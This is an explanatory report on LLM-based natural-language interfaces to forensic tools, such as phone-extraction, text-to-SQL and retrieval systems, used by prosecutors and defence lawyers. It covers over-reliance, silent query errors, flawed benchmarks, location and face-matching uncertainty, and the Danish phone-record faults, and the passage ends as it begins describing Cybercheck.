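# Natural-language interfaces to specialised technical tools for prosecutors, lawyers and other non-experts, and the risks of over-reliance

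## What a natural-language interface to a technical tool does, and who uses one

A natural-language interface is software that turns a question in ordinary words into operations of a technical tool, and turns the results back into words. Developers now usually build these interfaces on large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The underlying tool, which holds or analyses the data, may be phone-forensics software, a program for tracing cryptocurrency payments, a face-matching system or a legal database. Trained examiners have traditionally operated forensic tools of this kind, and can also testify to the results. The interface opens the tools to prosecutors, defence lawyers and other non-experts who could not run them or judge their analysis unaided.

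Suppose a prosecutor has to decide whether to charge a man with supplying drugs. Police have seized his phone and an examiner has copied its contents. One phone can hold more than 60,000 images, messages and other data points, according to Cellebrite, a company that sells phone-extraction and analysis software to police and prosecutors. Usually the prosecutor eventually receives a report, on a USB drive or on paper, containing what the investigators judged relevant. If she has a question about it, she sends it back and waits for an answer. With a natural-language interface, she loads the extraction herself and types, "Did he arrange to meet the buyer in the week before 14 March?" A minute later she gets an answer saying that he proposed a meeting for the evening of the 12th, with links to two messages.

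### Four steps from question to decision

The software first converts her sentence into a query, which may be a set of search terms and dates or a statement in a formal query language. She may never see the query, and might not be able to read it if she did, so she cannot tell whether "the buyer" became one phone number or three, or whether voice notes counted as messages. Settings also affect how the software handles her question. Cellebrite's Genesis, released in 2026, has a function called Deep Investigator that reads the raw databases of phone apps. Cellebrite tells users they can run it on every question or let the software determine when it would help.

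The underlying tool then runs the query over the data in the extraction that it can decode, and returns a set of records. The prosecutor can open the records that the answer cites, but not those that the query missed, and she cannot see data from an app that the tool failed to decode. An empty result can look the same whether the man sent no such message or sent it through an app that the tool could not decode.

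Next a language model turns the records into prose by selecting, condensing and sometimes translating them. The prosecutor sees this part best. Genesis attaches citations and flags deleted messages, and Cellebrite's *The New Age of Digital Investigations* (2026), a sales brief, also lists "confidence indicators" for each finding. The prosecutor does not see material that the search returned but the model left out. Cellebrite says users can see how Genesis generated each answer, but describes this display only in general terms.

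In the last step, the prosecutor decides whether to charge the man, apply for another warrant, or tell the defence that the phone holds nothing in his favour. A supervisor, defence lawyer or judge may learn of her decision and the two cited messages without learning what she asked. A log helps with this by preserving who asked what and when, which is useful in a later dispute, but it cannot establish that the answer was complete. Cellebrite says that Guardian Investigate, another of its products, records every AI interaction with a timestamp and a user.

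### Kinds of error and kinds of reliance

A mistake in any of the software's three steps can reach the prosecutor as a silent failure, a plausible but wrong result with no error message. Some of these are *errors of commission*, a term for both a false statement in the output and the user's act of following one. For example, the answer attributes to the accused a message that his brother sent, and the prosecutor repeats the claim in the charging document. An *error of omission* is something relevant that the output leaves out, or that the user misses because the tool did not flag it. For example, the answer does not mention that the accused cancelled the meeting on the 11th, and nobody opens the conversation. Jenia Turner, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, describes the most serious version in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Turner on AI Discovery in Criminal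 Cases* (2026). A prosecutor relies uncritically on AI to look for exculpatory evidence, the AI fails to find it, and an innocent person may go to prison.

Three terms describe how people rely on a tool's output. *Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other information, including one's own correct judgment. For example, a prosecutor correctly reads a message as being about football kit, then changes her mind because the tool labels it drug talk. *Over-reliance* is broader and means acting on wrong output, whatever the cause. A defence lawyer with forty files and one free hour might advise a guilty plea based on a mistaken timeline. He may have no special faith in machines and just lack the time to check. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A prosecutor does this when she keeps a timeline entry that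 the original message supports and removes one that names the wrong sender. A lawyer who refuses every answer also fails this standard, because she rejects the correct ones too.

### The products and what their makers say they do

Cellebrite put Genesis into early access in March 2026 and released it to state and local agencies in North America in June. By then, more than 800 users in 300 agencies had tried it on live cases, according to a company announcement published by Forensic Focus, *Cellebrite Launches The New Age Of Investigations With Genesis, Now Generally Available* (2026). In August, Cellebrite (2026) extended it to private organisations and reported that it was available in Australia and the United Kingdom. Users upload more than 40 types of file, including phone extractions, call records, jail calls, emails and disk images, and ask questions across all of them. The software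 returns timelines, maps, lists of contacts and links to the source items. Cellebrite says that Genesis answers only from the uploaded evidence and does not search the internet, and that investigators can limit a search to the terms of their warrant.

Ramot (2026), who heads Cellebrite's AI centre, writes in *The New Age Of Investigations* that the company built Genesis for investigators but that anyone in the investigative workflow can use it and does. The product page lists prosecutors among its users. An annual subscription covers an unlimited number of people in an organisation, so the price doesn't limit the tool to trained examiners.

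The announcement and the product page give speeds and testimonials but no error rate. A sheriff's lieutenant in Calcasieu Parish, Louisiana, reports that Genesis found 16 previously unidentified victims from three suspects' devices in 15 minutes, where manual review would have taken an estimated two weeks. That is a striking result if it holds up, but it doesn't show how many victims Genesis missed that a manual review would have found. The advisory firm Interpath provides a more informative testimonial. Its staff had spent months working out who was involved in a suspected financial fraud, and Genesis reached the same information in minutes. This result can be compared with a human answer, but it is one case, the vendor chose to publicise it, and the staff knew what they were looking for. The product page also advertises a suspected abuse case in which the software narrowed 10,000 video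 and audio files to the top 20, but how well it worked depends on whether the other 9,980 included relevant files.

Guardian Investigate, which Cellebrite (2026) launched worldwide in March, puts a similar question box inside a case-management system, where a team also assigns tasks and shares files. The company's guide suggests prompts such as "What vehicles are mentioned in this case?" and advertises the method with the words "No SQL. No script. No specialist." (SQL is the standard language for querying databases.) The listed functions go well beyond search and include looking for times when two suspects were in the same place, flagging contradictions between a statement and the phone data, and recommending what to investigate next. The guide is inconsistent about how far to trust these outputs. It calls every output a starting point that an investigator must validate, yet it recommends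 the case summary to prosecutors preparing for arraignment, the first court hearing on the charges, on the grounds that the summary is reliable and saves them from reading the full file.

Belkasoft's *A Large Language Model in Digital Forensics* (2024) presents BelkaGPT, an older competitor, as the first offline AI assistant inside a forensic tool. It runs on the user's own machine and answers questions about data that Belkasoft X, the company's main program, has extracted. Offline processing keeps intimate material on the premises but does not affect whether the answers are correct.

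Public bodies and universities are also building these interfaces. *Deep Reasoning and Large Context Windows* (Henseler and Meconi, 2025) describes the Hansken Copilot, a prototype assistant for Hansken, the Netherlands Forensic Institute's platform for searching seized data. A language model on the investigator's own workstation summarises and translates material, picks out names and places, and writes queries in Hansken's query language. Only a small pilot group could take part because most Hansken users lack the graphics processors needed to run the model. Early feedback was positive, but accuracy had yet to be measured. In a separate trial, the researchers gave complete chats from an invented drug-lab case to OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024. It took about a minute to produce a chronology and point out contradictions between suspects, but the researchers did not report how many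 mistakes it made.

Legal Laysplainer, which three graduate students at Arizona State University built for a course, explains digital evidence in plain language to judges, lawyers, jurors and police, but does not search a suspect's phone. According to ASU News' *Digital crimes leave data trails*, the students used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from passages fetched for the question. The passages come from US Department of Justice and National Institute of Justice documents and earlier case materials. A second language model scores the explanations for stability, readability and faithfulness to the sources. The students had not yet tested the tool on people, so it is unknown whether the explanations improve jurors' understanding of the evidence or only make them feel that they understand it better.

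### How prosecutors' offices use them

The Salt Lake County District Attorney's office in Utah uses AI to review evidence and do legal research. District Attorney Sim Gill described the limits on this use in KSL's *Salt Lake County prosecutors using AI to review evidence*. The research tools run in closed systems rather than on public platforms, which matters because the office handles protected information. They help lawyers find relevant cases, organise information and examine the other side's arguments. Prosecutors must still read the source material and verify its accuracy themselves. The office does not use AI to write court motions or make substantive legal decisions.

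These sensible rules guard much better against false statements than against omissions. A prosecutor who reads every cited source will catch a false statement about it. But Gill also values the technology because it narrows the material that needs a closer look, and a prosecutor who reads only that material won't see what the software wrongly set aside.

Salt Lake County's caution appears to be common. In Turner's survey, prosecutors and defence lawyers reported using AI selectively, for tasks where they think the risk is low or human review can reduce it. These self-reports are weaker evidence than a record of what the lawyers did. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *United States of America* (2026) found no systematic or widespread training for judges, prosecutors or defence counsel, although prosecutors and defence lawyers both use AI tools. For example, prosecutors use NiCE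 Justice to transcribe recordings and look for connections in evidence, and defence lawyers use JusticeText to review body-camera footage.

Some offices, such as the Ocean County Prosecutor's Office in New Jersey, have their own examiners. The director of its laboratory praises Genesis as a starting point and adds that "our team still validates everything, as they should". Cellebrite also assumes in its guidance that subject-matter experts will validate the findings. A prosecutor who adopted the tool to avoid waiting for those experts may use the findings before anyone has validated them.

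### The case for direct access

The University of Warwick's *The Role of AI in Digital Forensics* describes a domestic abuse case in England or Wales, recorded in 2022, in which officers promised to return a woman's phone within 24 hours and kept it for 275 days. Even then, analysts had supplied only part of the data, and the WhatsApp messages that were her main evidence still awaited detailed review. Government and police leaders have since promised to return adult rape victims' phones within a day, but the police inspectorate has warned of considerable backlogs. A natural-language interface could shorten the kind of review still outstanding in this case, but not the queue for extracting data from phones.

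Cellebrite extends the argument to charging, saying that prosecutors decide later when investigators fall behind. In the company's 2026 survey, 68% of investigators named review time as their biggest difficulty. A senior sales director at the company adds that a report contains what an investigator thought relevant, while a lawyer preparing for trial may need a pattern that nobody thought to include, such as a location that appears in two different sources. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but the point is a good one. Prosecutors do need different things from the evidence than investigators do, and being able to ask more questions without taking up anyone else's time is valuable.

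A prosecutor who uses a natural-language interface to search a phone still sees only a selection of its contents. The software chooses what to include in its answer, much as an investigator chooses what to include in a report, but she can ask the investigator why he left something out. Direct access improves on the report much more when she uses the answer to find and read the messages than when she reads only the answer.

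For defence lawyers, the alternative to such an interface is often not examining the evidence at all. *Defense Use of Digital Discovery in Criminal Cases* analyses records from the digital evidence platforms of four Texas counties between 2018 and 2020, and finds that a substantial number of defence lawyers in felony cases never opened the evidence the prosecution had disclosed. *Neglected Discovery* (Turner, 2024) reports interviews in which Texas defence lawyers attributed this to the overwhelming volume of evidence, a lack of technical skill and support, high caseloads, low pay and, in some cases, a lack of diligence. Making evidence easier to deliver will not solve these problems on its own. Cellebrite's Guardian Collaborate service lets a laboratory send a defence lawyer a phone extraction as a link that opens in a browser, but the lawyer still has to search through tens of thousands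 of items.

A public defender who cannot afford a forensic expert, and who would otherwise leave the file unopened, is better off asking questions about it through a natural-language interface. But she also has nobody to tell her if an answer came from the wrong query.

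## Turning a plain question into a query

How a query goes wrong depends on how the software gets from the question to the data. In text-to-SQL, a language model writes a database query in SQL. In retrieval-augmented generation, the software gives the model the passages closest in meaning to the question. In tool calling, the model chooses among functions that developers wrote in advance. A product can combine all three, and the user often can't tell which of them produced the answer.

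### Writing a database query

Many phone apps store messages and calls in databases that accept SQL. In text-to-SQL, the model receives the question and the *schema*, a list of the database's tables and columns. It then writes an SQL statement, which the database runs.

Rao, Swarnakar and Syed (2026), in *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL*, built a system of this kind for Chicago's public crime records, which cover 8.6 million incidents. When they gave the model the schema and a one-sentence instruction, 33% of its queries failed to run, mostly because it left out the quotation marks the database needs around capitalised column names. After they added ten rules about the database's conventions, failures fell to about 1.5%.

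They also built a version that checked each query before running it. The software rejected any command that would change the data, then had the database plan the query without executing it. If planning failed, the error message went back to the model, which had up to three attempts in all. This repaired all 160 queries that had failed at first, so every query the system produced could run.

Some of the queries that ran were still wrong. With four worked examples in the prompt, an average of 88 queries ran for the 96 test questions, and 84 returned the right result. The other four passed because the check detects broken SQL but not valid SQL that answers a different question. It also couldn't detect that the developers had filled in missing incident dates with the most common date of the year. The remaining eight questions were legitimate, but a filter for irrelevant questions rejected them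 in every run before they reached the model. This made the checked version less accurate overall than the simple one, at 87.5% against 91.5%. Users can at least see a refusal and rephrase the question.

### Did A contact B?

Suppose a robbery took place in Chicago at 9 p.m. on 16 May 2026, and police have extracted the data from A's phone. A's number ends in 0101. B has two phones, with numbers ending in 0102 and 0103. The prosecutor asks, "Did A contact B in the week before the robbery?" The extraction contains four messages and one call. Its times are in UTC, the international reference time, which is five hours ahead of Chicago in May.

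| Table | Time (UTC) | From | To | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| messages | 2 May, 17:00 | 0101 (A) | 0102 (B) | "Happy birthday" |
| calls | 12 May, 15:30 | 0101 (A) | 0102 (B) | 94 seconds |
| messages | 13 May, 18:20 | 0101 (A) | 0103 (B) | "Can you get the van?" |
| messages | 14 May, 16:05 | 0102 (B) | 0101 (A) | "Still on for Saturday?" |
| messages | 17 May, 01:10 | 0101 (A) | 0102 (B) | "Outside now" |

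The model writes this query:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM messages
WHERE sender = '0101'
  AND recipient = '0102'
  AND sent_at >= '2026-05-09 21:00'
  AND sent_at <  '2026-05-16 21:00';
```

The query counts the messages from A's number to B's number between 9 p.m. on 9 May and 9 p.m. on 16 May. It runs without an error and returns 0, so the interface reports that A did not contact B in the week before the robbery. If the prosecutor sees the query, the dates will look right to her.

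The correct answer is yes, because the two were in contact four times that week. The query misses all four contacts, each for a different reason. Any one of these faults would be enough to produce a wrong "no" if the contact it hides were the only one.

A sent "Outside now" at 8:10 p.m. in Chicago, fifty minutes before the robbery. The database stores times in UTC, so it records the message as 01:10 on 17 May. That is after the query's cut-off, so the query misses what may be the most incriminating message on the phone. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar mistakes in four human-written queries, which stopped at the start of the last day instead of its end and so lost nearly all of that day's records.

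The query searches only for 0102, so it misses "Can you get the van?", which went to B's other phone. The schema doesn't show that both numbers belong to B. That fact may be in A's contact list under a nickname, or in a phone company's records that nobody has uploaded. Giving the model that fact along with the question might not be enough either. In a pilot analysis for *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, 24.2% of a model's failures came from ignoring necessary information that had accompanied the question.

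A rang B on 12 May and they spoke for a minute and a half. The query misses this call because it reads only the messages table, and calls are stored in another table.

The query covered messages A sent but not those A received, so it missed B's message to A on 14 May, "Still on for Saturday?" The model's reading is defensible, because receiving a message from someone isn't literally contacting them. But a prosecutor who suspects that two people planned a robbery usually wants to know whether they were in touch at all. The software used the narrower meaning without showing her that there was another.

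A query that finds all four contacts looks like this:

```sql
WITH contacts AS (
  SELECT sent_at AS time_utc, sender AS from_no, recipient AS to_no
  FROM messages
  UNION ALL
  SELECT started_at, caller, callee
  FROM calls
)
SELECT * FROM contacts
WHERE ((from_no = '0101' AND to_no IN ('0102', '0103'))
    OR (to_no = '0101' AND from_no IN ('0102', '0103')))
  AND time_utc >= '2026-05-10 02:00'
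  AND time_utc <  '2026-05-17 02:00';
```

Correcting only one of the faults would change the answer to yes but still leave out three of the four contacts. A prosecutor who got a yes based on a single message of small talk, like a birthday greeting, might not look for the other three.

The phone also contains no record of when the robbery happened, so the model has to get the time from the prosecutor or the case file. *PremiseSQL* (2026) tested models on questions with missing or faulty premises and found that they often filled the gap without saying so and wrote a query that made the question look answerable. Stronger instructions to challenge the question reduced this, but more of the remaining failures then came from reading too much into limited evidence in the database. In *UniQL* (2026), which compared different database systems, most failures by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, were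 likewise wrong values, filters, tables or columns in SQL that otherwise looked plausible.

### Fetching passages by meaning

Retrieval starts before anyone asks a question. The software splits the documents into passages, and an *embedding model* converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When the user types a question, the software converts it in the same way and scores every passage *p* against the question *q* by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

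similarity(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖)

A score of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means that they have little in common. The software keeps the highest-scoring passages, perhaps ten, and gives them to the language model with the question. The model then writes an answer, usually with citations. A basic similarity search contains no dates or names that could be wrong, so there is little to validate before it runs. Someone only has to decide how many passages to keep.

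Similarity search can find things that are hard to describe in an SQL query. *A Cloud-Native Architecture for Human-in-Control LLM-Assisted OpenSearch in Investigative Settings* (Puhani, Brehmer and Prieß, 2026) gives the example of conversations that express anxiety about a company's finances. Such conversations needn't share any particular word, so a keyword search may miss them, but their meanings are close enough for a similarity search to rank them highly.

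It works much less well for the question about A and B. Whether A contacted B depends on the sender, the recipient and the time, and the words "Outside now" have almost nothing in common with the prosecutor's question. The highest-ranking passages might instead be a message in which A tells a cousin not to contact him this week, and a news story about a different robbery.

The search also returns ten passages whether the phone holds 500 relevant messages or none. If the prosecutor asks how many times A contacted B, the model can count only the messages in those ten passages, so if there are forty messages, each in a separate passage, it can count ten at most. If none of the ten shows any contact, she learns only that the ten closest passages don't show it. Some systems discard passages below a minimum score, but an empty list then means only that nothing reached that score. A correct SQL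 query that returns zero establishes that the table has no matching row. Similarity search can't establish this however well it works, because it ranks passages by closeness without testing each one against a condition.

Puhani and colleagues' prototype, built at the state police of Schleswig-Holstein in Germany, tries to get the benefits of both approaches. The model receives the question and the structure of the search index, but never the evidence. It writes a query that can combine keywords, similarity and exact fields such as sender or date. A second model checks the query for known mistakes, such as searching for a person's name by meaning instead of in the sender field. The software then runs the query and displays it beside the documents it found. No model summarises those documents, so there is no generated summary that could contain invented evidence.

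In early tests the prototype wrote valid queries and corrected basic mistakes, but its developers have yet to measure how many relevant documents it finds. The benefit of a checking model is also uncertain. When Jin and colleagues used OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, to review human-written queries and their paired questions, it caught 138 of 161 faulty examples that experts had already identified. In the data that Thinking Machines describes, o3 caught only 24.5% of the errors that human reviewers flagged. Showing users the query helps only those who can recognise what is wrong with it.

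### Calling the tool's functions

With tool calling, the model receives a list of functions, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. The model produces a function's name and values for the inputs, and ordinary software runs the call. Before running it, the software can check that the function exists, that the dates are valid and that the user has permission to search the files. It can also ask the user to approve the call, but it can't easily check that the model chose the right function for the user's question.

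The Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, standardises these connections. A program called a server sits between the model and the underlying tool, publishes the list of functions and returns the results. The central point of *Chances and Challenges of the Model Context Protocol in Digital Forensics* (Hilgert, Jakobs and colleagues, 2025) is that the server's design determines how much the model has to work out for itself.

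Hilgert and colleagues give the example of a request to list the deleted files on a disk using The Sleuth Kit, a set of forensic programs that examiners run by typing commands. One server might let the model run any command in the kit. The model must then choose the program that lists files, write the command correctly and recognise the asterisk that marks a deleted file in the output. Another server might offer a function that runs the right program but leaves the model to interpret the output. The most restrictive design offers a function named `list_deleted_files_using_fls()`, which the model only has to select. Hilgert and colleagues argue that the analysis of evidence needs this last design, because examiners can test the function separately from the model.

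For A and B, an examiner could write a function called `find_contacts` that takes two people and two local times, converts the times to UTC, and searches both tables in both directions for every number linked to each person. She could test it on phones whose contents she knows, and the model would then need to supply only the names and times. Somebody would still have to link the second number to B. A bug in the function would affect everyone who used it, but it would be the same each time, so it would be easier to find than a mistake the model makes in some queries and not others.

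The protocol alone provides none of this protection. Official servers for common databases let the model query those databases directly, which brings back every fault in the A-and-B query. General-purpose database servers often allow writing as well as reading, so they are unsuitable for evidence unless modified. Function names can also mislead. A function called `extract_deleted_files()` might look in the recycle bin, use the disk's records of deleted files, or scan the disk for fragments of them. If it finds nothing, a lawyer needs to know which of these methods it used.

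Hilgert and colleagues also recommend that the server log every call with its inputs, output and time. In the robbery case, the log would let a defence expert see months later that the software had searched for only one of B's numbers. Their paper is a theoretical analysis without experiments, and they acknowledge that a model might not reliably use what the server returns. Still, their case for narrow functions is convincing for questions that come up in most investigations, such as who contacted whom and when, but weaker for unusual questions, since nobody will have written a function for them.

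### What accuracy scores tell a prosecutor

Researchers test text-to-SQL systems on questions that people have paired with reference queries. A system's query usually counts as correct if it returns the same result as the reference. One of the most widely used collections is BIRD, described in *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*. It has 12,751 pairs and 95 databases, in fields from hockey to healthcare, and supplies hints about what terms in the questions mean. Data engineers and database students scored 92.96% on it.

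Google Cloud explains that BIRD's separate track for single models restricts the extra software that developers often put around a model to raise its score. Google's Gemini-SQL2 led with 80.04% in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. Thinking Machines gives later figures of 82% for the top of the BIRD leaderboard and the mid-80s for GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5. It also reports that a model trained specially for the task scored 91.4% on a corrected set of BIRD questions. The model scored 93.0%, matching the human score, when it wrote 16 queries for each question and software chose one of those that gave the most common result. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) treat the human score as a proxy because it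 comes from BIRD's original test, not the corrected questions.

Progress has been faster still on XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*, which uses company databases that often have more than 1,000 columns. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 17.1% of the original tasks. By May 2026, the top system on Spider 2.0-Snow, a version of the test hosted on the Snowflake data platform, scored 90.31%.

Some of the reference answers behind these scores are wrong. Jin and colleagues had an AI agent review the questions and reference queries. Human SQL experts then judged every problem it raised and looked for similar ones. They found errors in 263 of the 498 questions (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, a widely used subset, and in 76 of the 121 questions (62.8%) with public reference queries in the August 2025 version of Spider 2.0-Snow. Spider's maintainers updated the reference queries that October. The most common problem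 in both collections was that the query's writer had misunderstood the data. For example, some BIRD questions asked who had posted something, but the reference query looked up who had edited it. Other questions were ambiguous, as the prosecutor's was in its use of "contact".

The researchers drew 100 questions at random from BIRD's development set, corrected the 48 that had errors and retested 16 systems. Twelve scores rose and four fell. CHESS went from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while the previous leader, Contextual-SQL, dropped to seventh. Systems moved five places on average, and the correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.32, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Each question is worth one percentage point, so some reshuffling among close competitors would be unsurprising, but a 19-point change is much harder to dismiss.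 An office that chose between two of these systems by published rank could easily have bought the worse one.

A matching result doesn't prove that a query is right, either. Thinking Machines reports that in a pilot training run, 32.8% of the queries that earned credit for a matching result were not fully equivalent to the reference query. One was supposed to find a customer's average spending per order but averaged the prices of individual items. The results matched because each of that customer's orders contained a single item. Similarly, a query that looks for only one of B's numbers gives the right answer on every phone where B has only one.

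The average score also hides large differences between questions. *LuthorSQL* (2026) reports that a small model scored 68% on BIRD's hidden test in November, with 77% on simple questions and 44% on challenging ones. *BIRD-History* (2026) tested specialised models on questions that depended on knowledge from an organisation's past queries. Models that had scored 67–69% on BIRD's development set scored 19–29% on these questions. Stronger models would probably do better on both tests, but a police database also has local codes and conventions that an outside developer may not know.

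A high score, then, is good evidence that a model can write correct SQL when the question is clear and someone has explained the database. It can help a prosecutor's office rule out a product that uses an outdated model. It is much weaker evidence of how accurately a complete forensic product answers questions about a seized phone. Even at a 93% success rate, a prosecutor who asked ten questions would have a 52% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, if the errors were independent. They aren't independent when the questions concern the same people, because software that doesn't have B's second number on record will miss it every time she asks about B.

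## Errors in the tool beneath the interface

Even a perfect query can produce a wrong answer, because the underlying tool may have misread the data or may only be able to give an estimate.

### What phone-forensics software decodes

Phone-forensics software copies a phone's files and then runs *parsers* on them. Each parser is code written for a particular app that extracts the sender, time and text of each message from the app's database. Cellebrite says it maintains parsers for tens of thousands of device profiles, and that messaging apps change their database layouts with every update. A parser written for last month's version may skip a new table or put a value under the wrong heading. If the software has no parser for an app, the app's messages stay in the extraction as an undecoded file. Cellebrite describes this work to explain why a general chatbot can't replace its software, but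 gives no error rates for its own parsers.

Forensic software can also make mistakes when it recovers deleted messages. Many phone apps use SQLite, a compact database format. When someone deletes a message, SQLite often marks the space as free but leaves the text there until new data overwrites it. Forensic software searches this free space for old records. But SQLite immediately overwrites the first few bytes of a deleted record, which help to show where each field begins. The software then has to infer the layout from what is left, and it may recover the words "bring the money" without a time or attach them to the wrong sender. An examiner can inspect the bytes and judge how much of the record is reliable, but a prosecutor who sees only the label "deleted" can't tell how much the software had to reconstruct.

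A phone estimates its location from satellites, nearby Wi-Fi networks or mobile masts, and often stores an error radius with the result. A satellite fix outdoors may be accurate to a few metres, while a fix from masts can be out by a kilometre or more.

### From a 1,500-metre circle to an address

In the robbery case, suppose the prosecutor asks, "Was A at the shop at 9 p.m. on 16 May?" The software searches the right phone and converts the time correctly. It finds one location fix, centred on the shop.

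| Stage | Information |
|---|---|
| Record on the phone | Latitude and longitude; 17 May, 02:00 UTC; radius 1,500 metres; source: mobile network |
| After the software looks up the nearest address | The shop's address; 17 May, 02:00 UTC |
| Answer | "Yes. A was at the shop at 9 p.m." |

A circle with a radius of 1,500 metres covers about 7 square kilometres (π × 1.5²). At Chicago's average population density, roughly 30,000 people live in an area that size. If the phone was equally likely to be anywhere in the circle, the chance that it was within 20 metres of the centre was (20 ÷ 1,500)², or about 1 in 5,600. The phone may also have been outside the circle, because Android defines the radius so that the circle contains the phone's true position only about 68% of the time.

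These figures come from the fix alone, and other evidence could change them a lot. If A lives above the shop, he may well have been there, but the fix adds little evidence that he was, since a phone 800 metres away could have produced the same record. The fix is much more useful against a claim that A was in Milwaukee that evening. An accurate answer would be that A's phone was probably within about 1,500 metres of the shop, and that the record can't show whether it was inside or who was carrying it.

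Christopher Corbitt, a police sergeant in Tallahassee, Florida, testified at four related murder trials that phone-mast evidence could show whether a handset's location was consistent with a general coverage area, but not its exact location or its user (Dan Markel Case Archive, *Christopher Corbitt Testimony & Transcripts*). In *Structuring the Evaluation of Location*, Casey (2020) warns that even trained forensic practitioners are prone to misinterpret location evidence from phones.

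### Candidate faces and grouped addresses

Face-matching software converts a photograph into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for the faces in a database. It returns a ranked list of candidates, and can do so even when the person in the photograph isn't in the database.

A minimum score removes the weakest candidates, but a large database contains many lookalikes. If an unrelated face passes the minimum once in a million comparisons, a search of ten million faces will produce ten false candidates on average. These will look convincing to a person comparing the photographs, because the software selected them for their resemblance. An interface that reports "This is John Smith, 91% match" presents a candidate as an identification. A prosecutor could also read 91% as the probability that the man is Smith, when it may only measure how similar the two images are.

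Blockchain tracing starts from a public record of payments between unnamed addresses. Tracing software uses rules of thumb to group addresses that seem to belong to the same owner. Suppose someone holds 0.4 bitcoin at one address and 0.7 at another, and pays a seller 1 bitcoin. The payment draws on both addresses and needs the secret keys to both, so the software assigns them to the same owner. The remaining 0.1 bitcoin, less a fee, usually goes to a new address as change. The software tries to identify this address and add it to the group. Someone then attaches a name to the group, perhaps from an exchange's customer records.

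The rule about shared payments fails when several people combine their payments in one transaction, for example by using the privacy technique CoinJoin. Unless the software recognises the technique, it treats strangers as one person. It can also mistake the seller's address for the change address. One wrong link merges two groups of addresses, and every later answer about either group may be wrong. At least one US court has admitted evidence from such tracing, but a prosecutor who reads "The suspect sent 1 bitcoin to a drug market" sees none of the assumptions behind it.

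### How warnings get lost

An examiner who works in the underlying tool can see the error radius, the ranked list and the apps that the tool failed to decode. Any of these can be lost before the results reach a language model. The radius has its own column in the data, so a function that returns only a time and an address drops it. Telling the model to mention uncertainty won't help, because it never received the radius. A similarity score may reach the model without any explanation of its scale, and the model may then report it as "high confidence".

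Notices about undecoded apps are especially easy to lose because they describe the whole extraction rather than any particular message. The software may keep them in a log or on a separate page. A search for messages leaves them out, so when it finds nothing, the prosecutor sees only "no messages found". An interface could avoid this by adding the list of undecoded apps to every empty result.

Information also gets lost when people pass files on. Cellebrite says that the report file its software produces is a simplified view of what the software extracted, and that converting it to PDF removes more metadata and the links between records. Cellebrite's AI products read the original report file, which avoids the losses from PDF conversion but can't restore data that no parser decoded. Wickramasekara, Breitinger and Scanlon describe measuring the accuracy of investigations and verifying automated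 processes as an open problem in *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models for Improving Digital Forensic Investigation* (2024).

### Denmark's missing phone records

Faults in trusted software can go unnoticed for years, as they did in the Horizon accounting system behind the British Post Office's prosecutions of its branch managers. Software that Danish police had used since 2010 to convert phone companies' records into a common format also had faults. Lentz and Sunde (2021), in *The use of historical call data records as evidence*, explain that the software sent each file when a timer ran out, for example after one hour, without checking that the conversion had finished, so some files lacked rows. The security company Sophos, citing the news agency AFP, gives the example of a phone that made five calls in an hour, of which the software sometimes registered only the first four.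 The conversion also shifted the recorded positions of some masts, mostly by about 220 metres.

Lentz and Sunde think that a shift this small would rarely affect a case. They consider missing rows much more dangerous, because the lost row might be the call that supported a defendant's alibi. Without it, the court might also conclude that he had lied about where he was. Lawyers reading the converted file could detect a missing row only by comparing the file with the phone company's raw data.

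Police corrected the fault on 8 March 2019, and the authorities told lawyers' organisations about it on 6 June. The later events appear in Den uafhængige kontrol- og styregruppe i teledatasagen's *Afrapportering* (2021), the final report of an independent group the justice minister appointed to oversee a review of past cases. In July, the Director of Public Prosecutions told prosecutors to be very cautious about treating a missing record as proof that there had been no communication. The same caution suits any interface that reports "no contact". On 18 August, after investigators also found errors in the phone companies' raw data, the Director stopped the use of phone records in court for two months. According to the digital-rights network EDRi, the ban covered trials and pre-trial detention, but police could still use the records in investigations.

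Denmark's justice ministry told parliament that the authorities had identified about 12,700 cases from 2010 to 2019 in which police had received phone records, and had reviewed about 5,000 of them (Justitsministeriet, 2022). They gave priority to cases in which the defendant had pleaded not guilty and received an immediate prison sentence, and to those in which the convicted person or a lawyer asked for a review. The ministry had earlier reported that none of the 5,000 gave grounds for asking a court to reopen the case (Justitsministeriet, 2021). Police districts also reconsidered more than 800 unsolved cases of serious violent crime and found that the errors gave no reason to resume any of the investigations.

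This evidence is reassuring about the contested convictions that led to prison. The systematic review didn't cover confessions, suspended sentences or fines. The oversight group saw no reason to expect a different result in those cases, but if a defendant had confessed after seeing an incomplete record, the case would have been reviewed only if someone had asked.

### Cybercheck's location reports

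Unlike the Danish reviewers, defence lawyers in the United States couldn't go back to the raw data behind reports from Cybercheck, a service that the Canadian company Global Intelligence sold to police. An investigator entered basic details of a case and received a written report placing a suspect's "cyber profile" near particular wireless devices at a particular time. The profile combined email addresses, phone numbers, aliases and other online identifiers. Adam Mosher, the company's founder, testified that the process was fully automated and used only public information.

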